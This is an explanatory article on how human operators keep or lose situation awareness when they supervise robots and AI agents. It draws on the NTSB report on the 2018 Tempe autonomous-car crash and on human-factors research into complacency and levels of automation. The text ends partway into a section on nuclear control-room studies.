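# Situation awareness in work with robots and AI agents: knowing the environment, knowing the agent, and staying in the loop

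## What situation awareness is and how automation erodes it

Situation awareness is what a person knows, at a given moment, about what is around them as they work, what it means and what is about to happen. The term comes from aviation, and researchers now use it for anyone whose surroundings change while they work, from air traffic controllers to drivers. An agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings, chooses among actions and carries them out with some independence. Its operator works with it or supervises it, and may have to correct it or take over. Operators need situation awareness of both the agent and the world it works in, but they tend to lose it once the agent does most of the work. When something then goes wrong, they react late or do the wrong thing. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

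### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's logs and cabin video. The following account comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

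The car had an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and the driving system and to take control in an emergency. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. During the crash trip, her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

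| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object; software classes it as a vehicle, not on the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Software reclasses it as an unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification flips between vehicle and unknown | |
| 2.6 | Software classes it as a bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling in the next lane | |
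| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; software registers an emergency and withholds braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software starts a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Every time the classification changed, the software dropped the object's tracking history, and with it the evidence that the object was moving across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian.

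The operator received none of this information, because the tablet on the dashboard showed only the route and the car's movement along it. When the software registered the emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber was worried about false alarms and unnecessary violent manoeuvres. That second was also the operator's chance to take over, but the car gave no alert when it began. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's factory-fitted collision warning would have alerted a driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman walked. Uber's test cars switched Volvo's systems off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two companies expected the radars to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing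 commands.

She could respond to an alert when she got one. About 19 minutes before the crash the driving system signalled that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. She had been watching television, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But the investigators also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and faulted Uber for doing too little to counter it. Uber's records are consistent with this. The company rarely checked its cabin videos, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators in them breaking its phone policy. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash,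 and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

### Three levels

Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on aircraft cockpits, gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2), and projecting what will happen next (level 3).

Someone heating a pan of milk sees small bubbles round the edge and the surface starting to lift (level 1). She understands that the milk is close to boiling (level 2) and expects it to boil over in a few seconds unless she turns down the heat (level 3). That expectation prompts her to turn it down in time. If she is in the next room, she has none of the three levels. A small child at the stove has only the first, and may keep watching the bubbles until the milk boils over.

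The Tempe operator lost level 1 awareness, and with it the higher levels. Seeing the pedestrian sooner might not have been enough, because she could have assumed that the car would slow down by itself. To act early, she would have had to expect that it would not. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that drivers who attend to the road are not monitoring it adequately unless they also understand how the situation will develop.

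### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller senses the state of something, acts on it, senses what the action did, and acts again. A person driving by hand runs several loops at once: correcting the steering in a fraction of a second, changing lanes and handling junctions over seconds to minutes, and choosing a route over minutes to hours. In supervisory control, the machine runs the fast loops, and the person sets its goals, watches it work and steps in when necessary.

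Merat and colleagues trace the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, but people used it for decades without agreeing on what it meant. They wrote their paper for a working group of specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, who started with fundamentally different ideas of what the loop was. They settled on two tests: whether the driver physically controls the vehicle, and whether the driver monitors the situation, including what any automation is doing.

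A driver who both controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. One who has handed over the controls but still monitors is on the loop. One who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats the three as parts of a continuum because a driver can be partly involved, for instance when the car steers but the wheel pushes back against the driver's hands.

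By these definitions, Uber's procedures called for an operator on the loop, but the operator was repeatedly out of it. The same terms apply to a person watching a warehouse robot or a drone. They are stricter than common usage, in which "human in the loop" often describes someone who is at best on it. A passenger can sleep if the system needs no supervision because, as Merat and colleagues point out, being out of the loop is a problem only where the design relies on the person.

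### How operators drop out

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little changes. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes.

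Complacency, which means checking automation less often than its real reliability warrants, seems to explain the Tempe operator's behavior better than fading vigilance alone. A complacent operator may be wide awake but busy with something else. The Tempe operator had put the phone in place before she set off, and she looked away longest, for 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road more than 23 minutes before the crash.

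*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic study of complacency. Across two experiments, 40 people worked a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. In the main condition they had three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, both by hand, while automation looked after a set of gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same group, describes the procedure in detail for 24 people.

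Each of four gauges had a pointer that jittered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted off centre. Usually the automation caught the fault, lit a red warning lamp and corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the gauge and press a key before the fault cleared. The experimenters told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, and that the automation was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed.

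The experimenters varied whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. For some participants, it caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) in every ten-minute block, and for others it caught 9 of 16 (56.25 percent). For another group, it alternated between these two rates from one block to the next.

The steady and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80 percent of the faults the automation missed, while the steady group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters shut off the gauge automation for the last 20 minutes. The steady group then improved but never reached the alternating group's level. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that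 people form when they first encounter a device and that hardens each time the device behaves the same way.

This is good evidence that people stop checking, since everyone had the same instructions and the alternating group faced an average of 4.5 missed faults per block, midway between the two steady groups. It is weaker evidence for the common claim that *better* automation makes people complacent. The two steady groups did not differ significantly in watchfulness, even though one group's automation missed almost half the faults and the other's missed one in eight, a result that surprised the experimenters.

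When the gauges were the participants' only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So complacency in this experiment reflected where busy people put their attention. Officially, the Tempe operator had little to do but watch, which should have put her closer to the efficient condition, but she took on a second task of her own.

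In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report complacency in both novices and experts and conclude that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in which people rely on an imperfect decision aid and so overlook what it misses or follow its wrong recommendations.

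Even an operator who keeps watching takes in less than one who is in control. A driver who is steering has to predict where the car will go, and learns immediately if the prediction was wrong. A supervisor can watch the same stretch of road without predicting anything. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave this passive processing as one explanation for the loss of awareness they measured under automation. Earlier work by Wickens and Kessel, which Merat and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Pilots who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect a change in how the controls behaved, and recovered from it less well, than pilots still in the loop.

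The pilots' trouble may have had as much to do with missing feedback. A driver steering by hand feels the road through the wheel and pedals, and loses some of that feedback when the car steers. Automation can also hide a fault while coping with it. Bainbridge described how an automatic controller compensates for a slowly developing failure, keeping the readings normal until it can no longer compensate and the operator faces the whole problem at once. At Tempe, the system's classification kept changing for more than four seconds, which was useful information, but no display showed it to the driver. Designers call the remedy transparency, meaning an interface that lets the operator understand what an agent intends, how it is doing and why.

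Skills are the last thing to erode, because they fade only after long disuse. Parasuraman and colleagues looked for short-term skill loss in a separate experiment, in which 18 people did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to automation for ten, and then took it back, repeating the cycle four times. Their performance after taking the task back was not significantly worse than before. Ten minutes is evidently too short to forget how to do something one has just practised. Bainbridge was concerned with operators who monitor for months, after which even experienced ones may have become inexperienced. Manual skill deteriorates over that kind of period, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, because how quickly people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it.

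### Why better automation can make it worse

Bainbridge's 1983 paper is still the best account of how these factors are connected. She argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that designers can't automate and gains two new ones, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring, for the reasons above. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If a computer was chosen because it decides faster or weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. Taking over is also hard, because operators have to do it in abnormal conditions that demand more skill than usual, and automation has left them out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual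 intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Few buyers of automation expect this, since they often buy it to save money on skilled workers.

Her argument assumes that the operator at least knows what the machine is currently doing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), examined what happens when the operator doesn't. Modern autopilots have many modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. A number entered for the descent, for example, sets an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in another. Some modes also change without a command from the pilot, such as when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another. Even an alert, skilled operator who is looking at the instruments can make this mistake and be surprised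 by what the automation does.

Cars now raise the same difficulty. Merat and colleagues list unnoticed mode transitions among the likely effects of vehicle automation. They point to vehicles that switch during a single trip between modes that need the driver's supervision and modes that do not. A driver who misses the switch may keep reading after the car has begun to need supervision.

Endsley named the general problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they have to. The NTSB made the same point in its analysis of the Tempe crash, writing that "the better the automation system, the more likely the operator is to become complacent", and cited older vigilance research in support.

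The argument is persuasive because a machine that hardly ever fails gives its operator no reason to check it and no practice at stepping in, and the operator has probably stopped expecting a failure by the time one happens. But the gauge experiment does not directly show that higher reliability makes operators less vigilant, since steady automation at 56 percent reliability reduced people's vigilance about as much as steady automation at 87.5 percent. Both levels are too low for a cockpit. The experimenters thought the problem could extend to automation that is 99 to 100 percent reliable, but they did not test that range. Much of the evidence came from aviation, and in 2018 Merat and colleagues called for more research on whether it applied to automated vehicles, particularly in real-world conditions.

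More reliable automation can still be safer despite the conundrum. Suppose a new version of a system fails a hundred times less often, but its operators pay less attention and now miss half the failures instead of a tenth. Uncaught failures still drop to a twentieth of what they were. The conundrum matters most where each uncaught failure can kill someone, or where the designer has relied on the operator to catch nearly all of them, as Uber did when it left emergency braking to the person in the driver's seat.

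An operator can lose track of the world around the agent (global awareness), of the agent itself (local awareness), or of both. The Tempe operator had lost both. She did not see the woman in the road or know that the car had failed to recognise her.

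## Listing what the operator must know about the environment and about the agent

An operator cannot keep track of everything, so a designer must first work out what the operator needs to know. Global awareness covers the task environment and the whole mission. Local awareness covers the agent's state, reasons, next steps and limits, and who has authority for what.

Local and global awareness both have all three of Endsley's levels. Someone supervising a delivery robot sees that it has stopped at a kerb (level 1), understands that it is waiting for a gap in the traffic (level 2) and expects it to set off when it detects one (level 3). All of this is local awareness. To judge whether the robot can cross safely, the supervisor also needs global awareness, such as knowing that a cyclist is about to come round the corner.

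### Names for the two kinds

The word "global" comes from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. They use "global SA" for what Endsley's model describes, and distinguish it from what an operator needs to understand an agent's "task parameters, logic, and predicted outcomes". Their own SAT model, which sorts what an agent should show its operator, deals with the agent. They give no matching name to awareness of the agent, and "local awareness" is a convenient label for it but not an established one.

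"Global" also has other meanings in related work. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a widely used test that, according to *Objective evaluation of situation awareness for dynamic decision makers in teleoperations*, began in the fighter cockpit. It is called global because it samples everything the operator ought to know, which can include the agent. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), people watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot, and were tested on their knowledge of the robot with SAGAT-style questions. In machine learning, a global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, while a local explanation accounts for a single output. Both kinds of explanation would improve an operator's local awareness, because both are about the agent.

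Researchers have divided awareness in several other ways. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, sorted 2,860 studies and found the literature increasingly fragmented, with researchers attributing awareness to people, machines, teams and whole systems. Four schemes deal directly with people who work alongside robots or AI:

- Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco, who studied search-and-rescue robots, proposed a scheme in 2003 that asks who is aware of whom. It covers what people know about robots, what robots know about people, what each group knows about its own members, and what people know about the overall mission.
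- Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, divides what a team of people and AI must know into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness.
- The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a US report on military teams, lists awareness of the task environment, of teammates and of oneself.
- Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe a team as a cycle of shared understanding, shared control and the world. The understanding covers the team, the task and communication, or who, what and how.

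None of these schemes lines up exactly with the division into global and local, but a rough match is possible.

| Scheme | Mostly global | Mostly local | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drury, Scholtz and Yanco | Robots' surroundings; progress of the mission | Robots' locations, identities, activities and status | What people know about each other; what robots know about people and other robots |
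| Endsley | Taskwork | Agent; teamwork | |
| National Academies | Task environment | Teammates | Oneself, such as one's own fatigue |
| Gao and colleagues | World; task | Team; communication; control | The AI's own understanding of the same things |

Drury, Scholtz and Yanco put a robot's surroundings in the same category as its status. This grouping makes sense for an operator who sees the world only through the robot's camera, since a broken camera cuts off information about both. It is less helpful for an operator who also has maps, weather reports and colleagues on the ground.

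The schemes also disagree about where the division of labour belongs. The National Academies committee puts it under the task environment, together with the modes of the automation, because responsibilities may shift between people and AI during a task. But an operator who wrongly believes that the agent is in charge of braking has misunderstood the agent, however well she knows the road. Treating the division of labour as part of local awareness is more useful, because it keeps designers from leaving it out when they list what the operator must know about the agent.

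In Endsley's threefold scheme, "agent SA" means what team members know about the agents they work with, but *A framework for representing agent and human situation awareness* (Jones, Connors and Endsley, 2011) uses the phrase for the agent's own awareness of its situation.

### One kind can fail without the other

Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) provide the best collection of examples in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*. They interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots in settings from mines and orchards to an aircraft parts factory.

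One of the drone operators described a flight in which dust was making it hard for the drone to move, so the operators had to switch off its collision avoidance. They presumably knew that the drone could no longer avoid obstacles on its own, so their local awareness was good enough. But their global awareness was not good enough for them to tell a solid object from the dust, and the drone hit the object.

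The opposite happened in the aircraft parts factory, where a worker shared a space with a robot that drilled and sanded. When the robot stopped moving to plan, the worker thought it had broken down, did things the robot's plan did not account for, and disrupted the process. Being in the same room let the worker see the surroundings very well but not understand what the robot was doing. More dangerously, an artist who worked with a milling robot went to change the tool without noticing that its tip was still feeding, and sparks flew.

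The two kinds of knowledge also depend on each other, because the agent's limits determine which facts about the environment matter. An operator in an apple orchard had to park a picking robot close to the trees. Uneven ground and worn wheels affected how quickly the robot braked. The operator was slow to understand this and parked too late, leaving the arm too little room to plan its movements and pick. An operator who knew about only one of these factors would have had the same trouble.

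An agent's behavior can also be evidence about the environment. Several of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed described a robot that was climbing a rocky slope very slowly. The operators could not judge the terrain from their screen, so they took control and forced it upward. The robot rolled over and broke the drone on its back. The operators seem to have read its slowness as a fault in the robot, but it was at least as likely a sign of a difficult slope.

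Operators may also know something about the environment that the agent does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives the example of a planning agent that works within three constraints. The operator knows from intelligence reports, which the agent cannot see, that one of the constraints no longer matters. If the agent explains that its plan rests on all three, she can tell it to ignore the outdated one. Without that explanation, she may never realise that the plan could be better, even though she has the right information about the environment.

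The operator also has to divide attention between the environment and the agent. Some interviewees said that people who trust a robot too little tend to "babysit" it and lose track of the mission. A designer cannot solve this by adding more information about the agent, because reading it takes the operator's time away from something else.

### Goal-directed task analysis

Goal-directed task analysis is Endsley's procedure for working out what an operator needs to know. According to the National Academies, researchers have used systematic methods of this kind extensively, including in military aviation and command and control. The analyst interviews experienced operators and works from their goals down to individual pieces of information:

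1. **Goals.** Ask what the operator is trying to achieve, then break the answer into smaller goals. "Find the missing person" is a goal. "Watch the map" is a task, and it may disappear when the equipment changes.
2. **Decisions.** For each goal, write down the decisions the operator has to make, as questions.
3. **Information.** For each decision, ask what the operator has to predict (level 3), what she has to understand in order to predict it (level 2), and which facts she has to perceive in order to understand it (level 1).
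4. **Checking.** Show the result to other experienced operators and correct it.

The analyst should ask what operators would ideally want to know, even if no current display shows it. Otherwise the analysis reproduces the gaps in the existing system. An analysis based on the tablet in the Tempe car, for example, would have left out what the car had detected. The analyst does not list facts that never change, such as a drone's top speed, because operators can learn those in training.

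An analyst who asks only about the mission will list only global items. For every decision the agent makes or influences, the analyst should also ask what the operator needs to know about the agent: what it is doing and why, what it will do next, how it will respond if she intervenes, and whether the decision is hers or the agent's.

#### A search with four drones

Suppose a walker has gone missing in a valley late on an autumn afternoon. One operator supervises four drones with thermal cameras. A planning agent, a program at her base, divides the ground among the drones, sets their routes, and revises them as conditions change. The operator can change any route, fly a drone by hand, or send a ground team to check something the drones have found.

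Her overall goal is to find the walker and get help there in time. Under it are three smaller goals, each with its own decisions:

| Goal | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Search the likeliest ground before dark | Is the planner searching in the right places? Should I redirect a drone? Can I count this area as searched? |
| Avoid losing a drone or hurting anyone | Should I bring a drone home early? Is anything else flying nearby? |
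| Get help to the walker | Is this heat source a person? Which ground team should I send? |

Take the decision whether to redirect drone 3. Working down through the three levels gives this:

| Level | About the environment | About the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Projecting | Where the walker could be in half an hour; when fog will reach the high ground | How long drone 3 could search somewhere new; how the planner will rearrange the other drones |
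| 2. Understanding | Which unsearched ground is now the likeliest | Why the planner chose the current route; whether it has the latest information |
| 1. Perceiving | Latest sighting; wind and visibility; ground already covered | Drone 3's position, battery and route; who controls it |

Now a farmer tells the police that he saw the walker heading for an old quarry, and the police tell the operator. The planner does not receive police messages. Drone 3 is searching along a stream and has 14 minutes of battery left. It needs 5 minutes to reach the quarry and 4 to fly from there to base, which leaves 5 minutes for searching the quarry, with no reserve. If drone 3 leaves the stream, the planner will also move drone 2 there from a nearby wood.

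An operator with only global awareness knows that the quarry is the best place to look. She may send drone 3 there without realising that it can stay for only five minutes, or that the wood will be left without a drone. An operator with only local awareness sees that the planner is working normally, so she has no reason to interfere. With both, she might send a drone with a fuller battery, or tell the planner about the sighting and let it work out the new routes.

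The planner marks ground as covered as soon as a drone has flown over it, but a thermal camera can miss a person under dense trees. To judge from the planner's map whether the wood has been searched, the operator has to know how thick the trees are, what the camera can miss, and what "covered" means on the map.

Working through the remaining decisions in the same way, and merging the duplicates, gives a short list for the whole search.

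**Global items**

- The walker's last known position, and where he or she could be by now
- Which ground remains unsearched, and how likely each part of it is
- Light, wind and fog, now and over the next hour
- Moving hazards, such as a rescue helicopter
- Where the ground teams are, and how soon they could reach a find

**Local items**

- Each drone's position, battery, radio link and faults
- The planner's current plan and the reasons for it
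- Which relevant facts the planner does not have
- What the planner and drones will do next, including if the operator intervenes or a radio link drops
- What the drones and the planner do badly in the present conditions
- Who controls each drone, and which decisions the planner makes without asking

Even this list is long. The first local item alone includes 16 readings, four for each drone. Goal-directed task analysis identifies what an operator may need during a mission but does not rank the items, because their importance changes from moment to moment.

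### Why the operator does not need everything all the time

Senaratne and colleagues dispute a common assumption in research on human-robot teams that the best operator knows everything at all times. They distinguish the awareness a situation requires from the awareness the operator has. They draw required awareness, which rises and falls during a mission, as a band because the operator can often learn something slightly early or late without harming the result. Actual awareness should stay within this band, and they name five ways it may not.

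| Mismatch | Meaning | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Excess | The operator keeps track of more than the job requires | People who are unwilling to delegate to a capable robot overload themselves |
| Incomplete | The operator has only part of the information | A weak radio link limits what operators know about a robot, so they struggle to decide what to do |
| Inaccurate | The operator believes something false | An operator keeps trying to get a robot through a doorway, not realising that it has caught on the frame |
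| Latency | The operator notices a need for help late | Two robots try to pass each other in a narrow tunnel while the operator is busy with another screen |
| Loss | The operator does not notice it at all | Robots drive themselves onto a train track and into a concrete pit while the operator attends to another robot |

Delayed action because of latency was the most common problem in the interviews, and 11 of the 16 people gave examples. This suggests that, for the search operator, the timing of information deserves as much thought as its availability.

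Of the 16 people, 14 said that operators needed more awareness when the task was harder or more important. Operators usually needed less when the robots were more capable or less prone to faults. Eight people said that the need grew with the number of robots, and some of them added that an operator with many robots should aim for a high-level picture, since nobody can follow each one in detail. Five said that they needed more awareness at the start of a mission, while they were still working out what was going on.

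More autonomy did not always reduce what the operator needed to know. Two interviewees had worked with a robot that could change its own level of autonomy. They had to notice each change and judge whether it was a good one. One described having to "fight for control", switching back and forth between driving the robot by hand and letting it drive itself.

All 16 people agreed that required awareness varies over time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the interviewers had explained the concept beforehand and asked how required awareness fluctuated during a mission, which invites agreement. Fourteen of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, and none considered themselves a novice. The study also relied on participants' memories and did not measure their awareness or performance during a mission. It is a good source of examples and of hypotheses about what raises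 or lowers the need for awareness, but it cannot show how much awareness any particular moment requires.

The main claim is still plausible. While all four drones have plenty of battery left, an operator who keeps checking the levels gains almost nothing and may miss a faint heat source in a camera image.

The need for awareness can rise faster than the operator can respond. Senaratne and colleagues argue that when the environment is easy or the robots are capable, even very low awareness will not harm the team's performance. That holds only while those conditions last, and at Tempe they changed within a few seconds.

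Operators can also be wrong to believe that something needs no attention. One interviewee noticed that a drone's battery was running out but was late to bring it back to a safe landing spot, having assumed that its built-in safeguards would always deal with such problems. The operator knew less about the limits of the safeguards than about the battery level.

A designer therefore has to decide when the operator needs each item on the list. In the search, the operator should always be able to see which ground still has to be covered and who controls each drone. She needs to know a drone's battery level only when it is nearly down to what the drone needs to get home, or when she is thinking of sending the drone somewhere else. The planner's reasons could wait until she asks for them, but then something has to prompt her to ask. An unexpected change of plan would do that if she noticed it.

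### Does awareness belong to the operator or to the whole system?

The ergonomist Neville Stanton and his colleagues object on more basic grounds to listing what one person must know. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, published in 2006, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and no single member has all of it. As Gao and colleagues summarise the theory, members have different views of the situation, each suited to their own tasks. These views have to be compatible but not identical. Members pass each other only what the receiver can interpret and use.

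On this account, the search can go well even if the operator does not know drone 3's battery level. The planner tracks the battery, brings the drone home in time, and notifies her only that it will be unavailable for 20 minutes. Showing her all the planner's data would add to her workload without improving the search.

Endsley's reply starts from the person who has to act. In 1995 she defined team awareness by whether each member has the awareness that his or her responsibilities require. The National Academies committee, which adopts her definition, points out that a piece of information does not help if one member has it but the member who needs it does not. At Tempe, the car had information that the operator needed but did not have.

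Supporters of the distributed view would not call that a success either. They would say that the car failed to pass on its information, and would probably agree with Endsley that the remedy is to get it to the driver. The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Endsley asks for shared awareness only where members' needs overlap, and she does not limit awareness to people. Jones and colleagues, including Endsley, considered how a software agent could develop level 2 and level 3 awareness, and what happens when its view conflicts with the operator's.

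The disagreement matters in practice when responsibilities change. Suppose the planner crashes during the search. The operator is suddenly responsible for four drones, one of which must turn back within two minutes, and much of the information the system had before the crash was in the planner. An analyst who had looked only at how well information flowed in normal operation might have approved this arrangement. With Endsley's test, the analyst would find the problem, as long as they counted taking over from a failed planner among the operator's responsibilities.

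The distributed view is more useful for tracing where information stopped. The farmer's sighting reached the police and then the operator, but no channel carried it to the planner. A list of what the operator must know would reveal that gap only if it also included what the planner is missing. Gao and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving the person and the AI separate cycles of understanding and action, both linked to a cycle for the team.

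Endsley's definition is the safer starting point for an operator who may have to take over. The search operator must be able to find out quickly, without asking the planner, which drone has to return first, though she doesn't have to watch the batteries while the planner monitors them.

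## Deciding how much the agent does and how many agents one person supervises

After working out what the operator must know, the designer decides how much of the work to give the agent and how many agents one operator will supervise.

### Four stages and ten levels

Designers used to treat automation as a choice between two options, with each task going either to the person or to the machine. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a finer division in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split the work into four stages, shown here with examples from a hospital:

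1. **Acquiring information.** A monitor draws attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms.
2. **Analysing information.** A program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. **Selecting an action.** The program recommends a treatment.
4. **Carrying out the action.** A pump delivers the drug.

A machine can do a great deal at one stage and nothing at the next. For example, a program may make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor.

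The machine's share of the work can also vary within a stage. For decisions, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-step scale that originated in a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
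| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. Moving from level 4 to level 5 may save the operator only a few button presses, while moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator isn't watching.

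Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analysis, deciding and acting the machine does in place of the operator. Automating a later stage or raising the level within a stage increases the degree. Some systems can't be clearly ranked against each other, such as a program that does all of the analysis but never suggests an action and one that does little analysis but suggests what to do.

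### What happens when the automation fails

The best-known early experiment on levels of automation is Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements:

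- The person decided without help.
- The system recommended a decision and the person made it.
- The system acted if the person consented.
- The system acted unless the person vetoed.
- The system decided alone.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding manually, while intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. People under full automation had perceived the facts (level 1) about as well as everyone else, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the route (level 2). Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause.

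This result suggests that a better display might not fix the problem, because the participants had already taken in the information. But their task was simple and they had nothing else to do, so the experiment provides little evidence about operators with several jobs, who may also miss the facts.

In a follow-up study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people worked on a continuously changing control task while the computer did varying shares of the monitoring, choosing and carrying out of actions. Having the computer carry out the actions helped most while the automation worked, but people who had stopped carrying them out recovered worse when it failed. Automating the choice between options improved situation awareness, perhaps because it gave people more time to look around.

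In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments of this kind. Few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The resulting correlation can range from +1, when more automation always goes with a higher score, to −1, when it always goes with a lower one.

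| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The averages combine conflicting results. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. The route-planning experiment by Endsley and Kiris is among those that fit the pattern best, with a correlation of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. The contrast was starkest when Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm. Awareness fell with every increase in automation,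 while routine performance improved and workload dropped.

Onnasch and her colleagues separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action, and found a much sharper trade-off. The degree of automation correlated +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Their explanation is that choosing actions keeps operators' understanding fresh, much as people remember words better when they have had to produce them. They advise designers who are seriously concerned about takeovers to keep the operator at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also reject the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because every increase seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk.

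The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is limited. In the paper's table of individual experiments, only two of the six have a result for performance after a breakdown, and both come from the laboratory of two of the meta-analysis's authors. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. It makes sense to be more careful once a machine starts to select actions, but nobody has shown that performance generally drops off at that point.

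### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing real work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies from nuclear plant simulators.

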